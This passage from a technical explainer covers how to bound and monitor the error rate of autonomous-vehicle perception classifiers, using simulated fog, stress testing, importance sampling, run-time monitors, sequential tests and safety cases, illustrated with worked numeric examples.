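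To detect this, Safaei and colleagues search for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change form a map of the evidence the network relies on. They compare the maps for the real and simulated versions of a scene. Across ten image generators and three perception models, how closely the images or outputs matched was at best weakly related to how closely the maps matched. The maps also revealed a false cue the researchers had planted, which a comparison of outputs missed.

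The search for the smallest change is approximate, and all ten generators used the same collection of street scenes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that agreement in light fog will continue in dense fog. If the classifier recognises simulated pedestrians by a faint outline left by the rendering, it may keep finding them in fog so dense that it would miss real ones.

Training experiments provide indirect evidence. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on artificial fog and then fine-tuned them on real fog images. With the usual settings, these detectors did worse on real fog than detectors trained without the artificial images. With a learning rate ten times higher, they did slightly better, by at most 0.012 on a detection score that runs from 0 to 1. The real images also came from a different region and camera, so the fog may not be the only cause of these results. *How Real is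 CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found that detectors trained only on simulated data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness, did poorly on real recordings.

### Searching for failures

Random simulated scenes rarely contain the unusual combinations that cause errors. **Adaptive stress testing** looks for them with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A program adds disturbances x₁, x₂, … to a simulated scene, one step at a time. It gets a reward if the perception system fails, and a larger one if the disturbances were probable. In effect it looks for the failure that maximises

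p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_T),

where p is the engineers' model of how often each disturbance occurs. Without the probabilities, the program would soon discover that a detector fails when nothing is visible, which is not useful to know.

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of search to systems that track objects with lidar and predict their movements. They added simulated rain, fog and snow to recorded drives. The search found probable failures with smaller disturbances than the methods they compared it with.

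A failure found this way proves that an error is possible, at least in the simulator, but does not show how common such errors are. If a search produces 500 failures in 1,000 scenes, that does not mean the error rate is 50%, because the program chose scenes to cause failures. A search that finds no failures does not bound the error rate either, since it may have searched poorly. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that injecting disturbances identifies single vulnerable inputs but does not analyse the range of inputs around them.

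**Importance sampling** can turn deliberately chosen scenes into a rate. It uses the same identity as reweighting a test set, except that the engineers choose the distribution they sample from. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in the target and q(x) the probability with which the engineers sample it. With n simulated scenes, the estimated error rate is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if q is above zero wherever an error can occur.

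Suppose a search shows that the example classifier often misses pedestrians when low sun, a wet road and dark clothing coincide, a combination that occurs in one scene in 10,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 scenes and give half of them this combination. The classifier makes 200 errors in those 500 scenes and none in the other 500. Each error has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated error rate is 200 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 25,000. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would need about 5 million scenes to see 200 errors.

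The estimate is precise only if the component makes no errors in ordinary conditions. Each of the other 500 scenes has a weight of about 2, so one error among them would have added 0.2 percentage points, fifty times the whole estimate. By the rule of three, 500 scenes without an error can't bound the error rate in ordinary conditions below 0.6%. Importance sampling greatly reduces the testing needed for failures that engineers already know about, but the bound still depends on how thoroughly they test everything else.

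The probability p needs support as well. If low sun occurs in a tenth of scenes, wet roads in a twentieth and dark clothing in a fiftieth, multiplying them gives one in 10,000, which assumes the three are independent. In winter the sun is low, roads are often wet and people may wear darker coats, so the combination could be several times as common, and the error rate would rise in proportion.

### Adding up the conditions

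Results from recorded and simulated tests can be combined once each condition has a frequency. Let πₖ be the share of the target in condition k, Uₖ a bound on the error rate there, and π₀ the share in conditions that nobody has tested. Then

err(T) ≤ π₁U₁ + π₂U₂ + … + π₀.

The last term counts every untested input as an error. For the dense-fog variant, the total is 0.9 × 10.2% + 10%, or about 19%, as calculated earlier.

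Suppose engineers render 1,000 dense-fog images and the classifier is wrong on 300 of them. Using 30% instead of 100% as the error rate in dense fog lowers the overall error rate to 0.9 × 10.2% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 12%. Allowing for chance in both error counts raises it to about 13%. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that the simulated fog is easier to classify than real fog.

The operator can partly check this on light fog, for which it has labeled real images. Suppose the same program adds light fog to the clear test images and the classifier is wrong on 7% of them. Its error rate on the 500 real light-fog images was 11.6%, about 1.7 times as high. The gap suggests that the artificial fog is too easy, though differences between the scenes may explain some of it. If the same ratio held in dense fog, which is not guaranteed, the error rate there would be about 50%.

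The 30% also depends on how many of the rendered images contain pedestrians. Suppose half do, and the classifier misses 55% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the other images. If only one dense-fog image in ten on the real route contains a pedestrian, the error rate there is 10%. If the operator doesn't know that share, they have to use the higher of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, 55%, as the bound.

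| Assumption about dense fog (invented data) | Error rate in dense fog | Total for the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Every image is an error | 100% | 19% |
| Rendered images are realistic | 30% | 12% |
| Rendered fog is as much too easy as in light fog | 50% | 14% |
| Rendered images are realistic, but pedestrian share is unknown | 55% | 15% |

All the lower totals depend on the simulator. Dense fog makes up a tenth of the route, so a 10-point mistake in the error rate for dense fog changes the total by only one point. If dense fog made up half the route, the same mistake would change the total by five points.

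A condition such as "dense fog" also covers a range of visibilities. The 30% applies to the mix of visibilities the engineers rendered, and the rate may be far higher at 30 metres than at 80. Cleaveland and colleagues deal with the same problem when they divide a car's situation into a finite set of states. Their error intervals allow for both the limited number of labelled images and changes in the detector's behaviour within each state. In a driving simulator, their models were conservative, while simpler ones were not always.

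The frequencies can change after the test. If a bad winter doubled the share of coastal images with dense fog to 20%, the total would rise from 12% to 14% with no change in the classifier. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) apply this sum to two conditions, familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They criticize generated test sets for assuming a fixed frequency of unfamiliar inputs, and instead estimate that frequency during operation.

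### Covering the operational design domain

Engineers list the conditions in the operational design domain and test each one to keep the untested share small. Xia and colleagues explain that two international standards, ISO 34502 and ISO 34503, require driving tests to specify the road, traffic, environment and moving objects. The main entries include weather, visibility and road surface condition.

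Eight factors with four levels each have 65,536 combinations. Bounding the error rate at 1% in every combination would take 300 error-free images for each, or about 20 million in all. A common compromise is to include every pair of levels from different factors at least once, which takes only a few dozen well-chosen combinations. This can miss an error that occurs only when three factors coincide, like the one with low sun, a wet road and dark clothing.

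Testing 95% of the listed combinations does little to bound the error rate, because the other 5% could account for a fifth of the driving. The sum depends on the share of actual inputs that fall in tested conditions. That share can be overestimated if a tested category combines conditions that differ in important ways, such as fog with a dry lens and fog with a wet one.

The more serious objection is that the list leaves out the dangerous conditions. Developers collect training data for the conditions they have thought of, so the classifier is likely to do worst in those they haven't. The operator can estimate how common such conditions are with the Good-Turing method. If 25 conditions each appear in exactly one of the 5,000 coastal images, the estimated probability that the next image shows a condition not yet seen is 25/5,000, or 0.5%.

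This works only if the images are independent. In video, a rare condition lasts for many frames, so almost nothing appears exactly once and the estimate is far too low. The person sorting the images must also be able to tell the conditions apart by eye, so the method can't account for a fault that leaves no visible trace.

How much the missing conditions matter depends on the error rate being claimed. Counting them all as errors would add 0.5 percentage points to a 12% total, less than the uncertainty about the fog simulator. But if the operator wants to claim one error in a million, an untested share of 0.5% is 5,000 times too large, no matter how good the results are in the listed conditions.

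## Using a bound in operation: run-time monitors and whole-system claims

The 19% bound for the dense-fog variant depends on conditions that can change once the car is in service. Dense fog must stay at or below 10% of the images, light fog on the coast must be no harder for the classifier than light fog in the test set, and the camera must keep working as it did. A **run-time monitor** is a program that runs alongside the component and checks for signs that such a condition no longer holds, so that the car can slow down, stop or hand over to a person.

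### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. The team built one of each type for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

An **operational-design-domain monitor** compares measurements with written limits. One such monitor, for an aircraft, used the aircraft's position and angle to reject any picture taken outside a set approach path. A car's monitor could use visibility. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define the limits of an automated parking system this way, with five bands of fog ranging from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres.

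People can inspect such rules, but each rule needs a sensor to check it. The limits for the runway network exclude fog and rain, but the pictures came without weather records, so the monitor could check for neither. A car that cannot measure fog has the same problem, and NHTSA's examination of Tesla's driving software concerns low visibility. Learning the limits from data can also produce bad rules. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs with decision trees fitted to simulated drives, and one of the resulting rules seems reversed. When the car is moving faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain, the rule permits driving if visibility is below 2.6 km but not if it is better.

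An **out-of-distribution detector** compares each input with the training data. The one for the runway network measures a picture's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edge detail, and flags the picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training pictures. Many other detectors rely on the network itself, using, for example, its confidence or the distance between an image's internal features and those of the nearest training image. Dario and colleagues classify these separately as **out-of-model-scope monitors**, which look for signs that the component is making a mistake. Their monitor rejects a detection if its internal features fall outside the ranges that correct detections produced in training.

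The road signs described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) show why one type of monitor is not enough. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, so the domain's written limits would not exclude the sign. But the sign may hardly appear in the training data, and a comparison with that data might reveal this. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that does appear in the data, because of how the engineers set up the training. In that case, only evidence of trouble inside the network could give any warning.

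### From alarms to an error rate

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use an out-of-distribution detector's alarms to estimate how accurate a component is while it operates. Their method has four steps:

1. On labelled data, measure the component's accuracy on familiar and on unfamiliar inputs. Also measure the detector's hit rate h, the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate a, the share of familiar ones.
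2. In operation, record the share t of recent inputs that the detector flags.
3. Work out the share p of unfamiliar inputs. Since t = hp + a(1 − p), p = (t − a)/(h − a).
4. Multiply the two accuracies by 1 − p and p, and add them.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of dense-fog images and 5% of all others. In the dense-fog variant it flags 675 of the 5,000 images, or 13.5%, so the estimated share of dense fog is (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 10%. If the classifier's error rate is 30% in dense fog, as on the rendered images, and 8.6% elsewhere, its estimated error rate for the route is 10.7%.

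Step 3 uses the same algebra as black-box shift estimation and magnifies sampling error in the same way. With 5,000 images, the standard error of p is 0.6 percentage points. With only the last 100 images, it is 4 points, or 25 points if the detector is poor, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues leave the window length to the engineer. A shorter window responds sooner to a change in conditions but gives a noisier estimate.

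They tested the method on simulated streams of images from five collections. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's hit rate and the share of familiar inputs it lets through, so guessing scores 50%.

| Images | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Balanced accuracy, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in new surroundings | 94% | 24% to 27% | 90% |
| Wildlife from new cameras | 91% | 31% | 89% |
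| Office objects, new cameras | 39% | 5% | 89% |
| Household and office objects, new styles | 40% | 11% to 30% | 61% |
| Polyps, new hospitals and equipment | 87% | 33% to 74% | 75% |

The new estimates of accuracy were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. They were often ten times closer than the ordinary test score when unfamiliar images were common, but only about as close when such images were rare. No detector was best everywhere. The one that scored 89% on office objects scored 52% on objects in new surroundings, barely better than chance.

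Step 4 uses one accuracy figure for all unfamiliar images, so the estimate can be wrong when accuracy varies among them. With the polyp images, if engineers measure 74% at one new hospital and half the images later come from another, where the true figure is 33%, the method estimates about 80% accuracy when the truth is 60%. The streams also made the task easier because each batch was wholly familiar or wholly unfamiliar. When the researchers mixed the two within batches, the errors grew so much that judging images one at a time worked better.

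The detector's hit rate must also hold on the road. Suppose the engineers measured the 90% hit rate on artificial fog, but the detector flags only 60% of real dense-fog images. It then flags 10.5% of the route, and the formula gives a dense-fog share of 6.5%. An operator who counts all dense fog as errors would lower the bound from 19% to 16%, although the route has not changed.

A monitor can also reduce harm directly if the car slows down at every alarm. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues add a branch to the calculation so that only errors on unflagged images count. In the variant, with a hit rate of 90%, unflagged dense fog makes up 1% of all images. Other unflagged images make up 85.5%, and at an error rate of 8.6% they add errors on 7.4% of all images. Even if the classifier is wrong on every dense-fog image, unflagged errors make up 8.4% of all images, compared with 17.7% without the monitor.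 Most of these remaining errors occur in clear weather and light fog, where the monitor is not meant to raise an alarm.

The same calculation works with costs in place of errors. For polyps, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues set the cost of a correct detection at $635, a check by a clinician at about $1,900 and a missed polyp at $6,735. Once about 40% of the images were unfamiliar, a system without a monitor cost more than having a clinician check every patient. With a monitor, that threshold rose to about 90%. Making the monitor more accurate saved more than making the classifier more accurate by the same amount. However, the method greatly underestimated the cost of the system without a monitor when unfamiliar images were common.

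### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

This all assumes that the component does worse on inputs that the detector flags as unfamiliar. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this assumption with radar images of ten types of target. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated images with heavy noise added. They then measured how far each new image's internal features were from those of the nearest training image, and flagged the image if that distance exceeded a threshold. About 1% of familiar images exceed this threshold. The table shows results for two of the copies.

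| Test images | Network A: flagged | Network A: right | Network D: flagged | Network D: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no added noise | 66% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Real | 30% | 69% | 32% | 87% |
| Real, steeper angle | 88% | 26% | 96% | 81% |

Both networks were most accurate on simulated images that the detector mostly rejected, and less accurate on real ones that it mostly accepted. At the steeper angle, the detector flagged slightly more of network D's images than of network A's, although D was right three times as often. Across all 50 copies, the share of images the detector judged familiar correlated statistically significantly with accuracy on only one of four data sets, and that correlation was weak (0.36).

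Among the real images, network A was right on 76% of those the detector accepted and 52% of those it flagged. An alarm can therefore be a reason for caution about a single image even when the share of alarms is weak evidence about the overall error rate.

The runway experiment allows a similar comparison for all three types of monitor. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the 2,212 test pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

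| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers let through | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors halve the number of wrong answers that get through, but they also reject 41% of all pictures. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut the wrong answers nearly as much, from 20.2% to 12.0%. This comparison slightly understates the value of the operating limits, because a picture from outside the approach path should be rejected even if the network gets it right.

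Artificial fog makes the trade-off worse. In the thickest fog, the out-of-distribution detector let through wrong answers on only 1.2% of images, but it accepted just 5% of images. In the thinnest fog, the error rate among accepted images was 25.5%, slightly higher than with no monitor (24.2%). Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable in rare conditions. On a coast where 70% of images show fog, a high rejection rate would leave the car stationary for much of the day. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

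Training a monitor on the component's actual mistakes works better, at least in familiar conditions. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) labelled about 64,000 photographs by whether a detector had missed anyone. They trained a monitor to compare the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and to reject a photograph when the two disagree. They set the threshold so that the monitor rejects 5% of the photographs in which the detector found everyone.

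The detector found 64.3% of the people without a monitor and 84.5% in the photographs that the new monitor accepted. When three ordinary out-of-distribution detectors selected the photographs instead, it found between 65.1% and 65.5%. The new monitor helped less in new conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the accepted images. On average over six unfamiliar kinds of picture, including cartoons and sketches, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims about 85% for new kinds of picture as well, but its own results contradict this.

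### Alarms that allow for repeated looks

An operator who gets some labels in service can test directly whether the error rate has risen above its bound. But the operator will repeat the test, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is run on fresh data every day, the probability of at least one false alarm within 100 days is above 99%, even if nothing has changed.

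**Sequential tests** keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α, however often the operator looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed such tests for deployed models in 2022. One way to build one is as a bet against the claim that the error rate is at most p₀. Start with a stake of 1, and after each labelled image multiply it by

1 + λ(ℓ − p₀),

where ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1/p₀ that sets the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the factor averages at most 1, so the bet has no expected profit. Ville's inequality, a relative of Markov's inequality, then says that the stake ever reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. For α = 5%, the operator raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

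With the coastal bound of 10.2% as p₀ and λ set to 1.07, each error multiplies the stake by 1.96 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.89. If the true error rate has risen to 20%, the stake reaches 20 after about 70 labelled images. If it has risen only to 12%, the operator needs a smaller λ and about 1,800 labelled images. The guarantee requires the probability of an error to stay at or below p₀ regardless of earlier results. Neighbouring video frames do not meet this condition, so the operator should use one image per scene.

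A test of this kind is not triggered by harmless changes. For example, a new camera might leave a faint trace in every image without causing extra errors. A comparison of old and new images would soon raise an alarm, but the bet on errors would not.

Without labels, the operator needs a substitute for ℓ. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) use a second model that predicts which answers are wrong. Suppose such a model flags 60% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones. At an error rate of 10.2%, it flags 9.7% of images, so the operator can bet against the claim that it flags at most 9.7%. The false-alarm guarantee now holds only if the 60% and 4% carry over to the new conditions. If the second model fails to flag the classifier's errors in dense fog, the error rate can rise without an alarm.

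**Conformal martingales** test exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction, by betting against it. A run of scores that rank unusually high or low among the earlier ones is evidence of a change. The score can be the classifier's confidence, which needs no labels. On the coast, the extra fog would set off an alarm almost at once. Weighted conformal martingales use the importance weights from reweighting to account for a change the operator already knows about, so an alarm points to something else, such as dew on the lens. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its prediction sets to the change without testing for it.

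### From a miss rate to a collision rate

A claim about the car's collisions needs a bound on the classifier's miss rate, separate from the bound on its overall error rate. If 10% of the coastal images show a pedestrian, the classifier could miss every one of them and still satisfy the 10.2% bound. The miss rate probably needs a different bound for each distance, because the car has time for another look after a miss at 80 metres but not after one at 15 metres.

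Cleaveland and colleagues show how to put such bounds into a model of an emergency-braking system. The system runs in a loop in which the car's speed and distance from an obstacle determine the camera image, the perception component reports whether it detects an obstacle, and the controller brakes or doesn't, which sets the next distance and speed. They divide distances and speeds into a finite number of states and model the loop as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

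Earlier models of this type gave each distance a single detection probability, estimated from test data and treated as exact. Cleaveland and colleagues instead use their error intervals, with logistic regression to estimate how detection varies within a state. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of staying safe across all values within the intervals. They prove that, with high probability over the labelled data, the real system's probability of staying safe is at least this high.

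Suppose a car can stop in time if it detects a pedestrian in at least one of three distance bands, and tests give miss rates of 20%, 10% and 5%. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of missing the pedestrian in all three. Using upper confidence limits of 30%, 15% and 8% instead raises that to 0.36%. If each limit holds with 98.3% confidence, all three hold together with at least 95% confidence. These limits come from labelled images, so to do the same calculation for the coast, the operator would need a bound on the miss rate there for each band, either from labels or from one of the methods that replace them.

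Multiplying the miss rates of the three bands is the weak point, because a Markov model's predictions depend only on the current state. If the state contains only distance and speed, a miss in one band doesn't make a miss in the next any more likely. But a pedestrian whom the classifier missed at 50 metres because of her dark coat is still wearing it at 30, so the classifier is more likely to miss her again. If one cause accounts for the misses in all three bands, the chance of missing her every time is 5%, the miss rate in the last band. That is fifty times the result of the first calculation. Engineers can add the cause to the state, but only if they know what it is and have labelled images for it.

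The same applies to consecutive frames. Let m be the average miss rate and r the probability that the component misses a pedestrian in a frame, given that it missed her in the one before. The probability that it misses her in k given frames in a row is then

m · r^(k − 1).

With m = 5% and ten frames, which is one second of video at ten frames a second, the result depends almost entirely on r:

| Chance that a miss repeats in the next frame (r) | Chance of missing her in all ten frames |
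|---|---|
| 5% (independent misses) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 5% |

A component that misses 4% of frames with r = 99% overlooks a pedestrian for the whole second 3.7% of the time. That is nearly 400 times as often as one that misses 5% of frames with r = 50%, so the component with the lower average miss rate is the more dangerous one. A test set of separate photographs can't be used to estimate r, and labelled video from clear weather may give too low a value for fog, which hides the same person for many frames.

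The last row doesn't depend on r. The component can't miss a person in all ten frames more often than it misses the person in any one of them, so a valid bound on the single-frame miss rate also bounds the rate of missing the person for the whole second. This bound is pessimistic, but an operator without labelled video from the new conditions has no better one.

Some monitors look for errors over time, such as the checks Dario and colleagues mention for objects that appear and vanish between frames. These checks can flag a pedestrian whom the detector finds, loses and finds again, but not one whom it never finds.

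### Perception contracts

For a component that estimates a number, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, engineers can limit the size of each error and design the controller to tolerate it. A **perception contract** is a rule that gives, for each true state of the system, a set of outputs that the component may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state its two conditions:

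- **Conformance:** in every permitted state and environment, the component's actual output is in the set.
- **Correctness:** whichever output in the set the controller receives, it keeps the system safe.

Engineers can check correctness by analysing the controller and the vehicle, but they have to support conformance with data because it is a claim about the trained network.

The true state is unknown while the car is driving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to calculate every state that could have produced a given output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were true. Suppose the contract limits errors in distance to 15%, and the component reports 40 metres. The vehicle ahead is then between 35 and 47 metres away, and the controller plans for 35. If the car needs 32 metres to stop, it doesn't have to brake yet. But if dense fog makes the component overestimate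 distances by 40%, the vehicle is 29 metres away and the car can't stop in time.

Working out this set of states exactly is difficult, so Miao and colleagues learned it from data with a Bayesian neural network. They tested it in simulated cruise control, with different weather and roads, on 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The corrected system stayed safe in 33 (73%) and failed in 12. This success rate doesn't measure the system's overall safety, because the original had failed in every scenario tested. The corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average, so the controller wasn't just braking constantly. Miao and colleagues suggest that the 12 failures may have happened because the learned set did not always contain the true state.

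Conformal prediction can supply a set of distances with a known coverage, but a contract allows no exceptions. At 99% coverage and ten frames a second, the true distance falls outside the set about six times a minute on average. Whether this matters again depends on whether the exceptions are scattered or consecutive.

### Assumptions in a safety case

Developers present their evidence for such a system in a **safety case**, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured argument. Engineers start from what could harm people, derive a requirement for each component, and then argue that the component meets it in the stated conditions. A bound on the error rate would be evidence that the perception component meets one of these requirements. Hodge and colleagues add that the case must cover the system's whole working life and include a plan for monitoring its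 assumptions and responding to alarms.

The stated conditions are usually the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues report that EASA, the European aviation regulator, applies the same idea to learned components, and that safety authorities recommend collecting training data that represents those conditions. This is difficult. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 existing training pictures of runways against their own limits, only 64% were within them.

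For the coastal route, the plan would have to cover at least three assumptions behind the 19% bound:

| Assumption | Possible check in service | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog is at most 10% of images | Visibility sensor in the car | Fog banks beyond the sensor's reach |
| Light fog is no harder than in the test set | Labels for a random sample, with a sequential test | People whom the annotators cannot see either |
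| The camera works as before | Inspection, or comparison with a second camera | Dew that forms on both lenses |

The checks also work at different speeds. A visibility sensor can respond within seconds, so the car can slow down before it enters the fog. A sequential test that needs 70 labelled images from separate scenes may take days, during which the car keeps driving with a bound that no longer holds. Engineers can limit the harm by having the car drive more slowly in light fog until they have enough labels.
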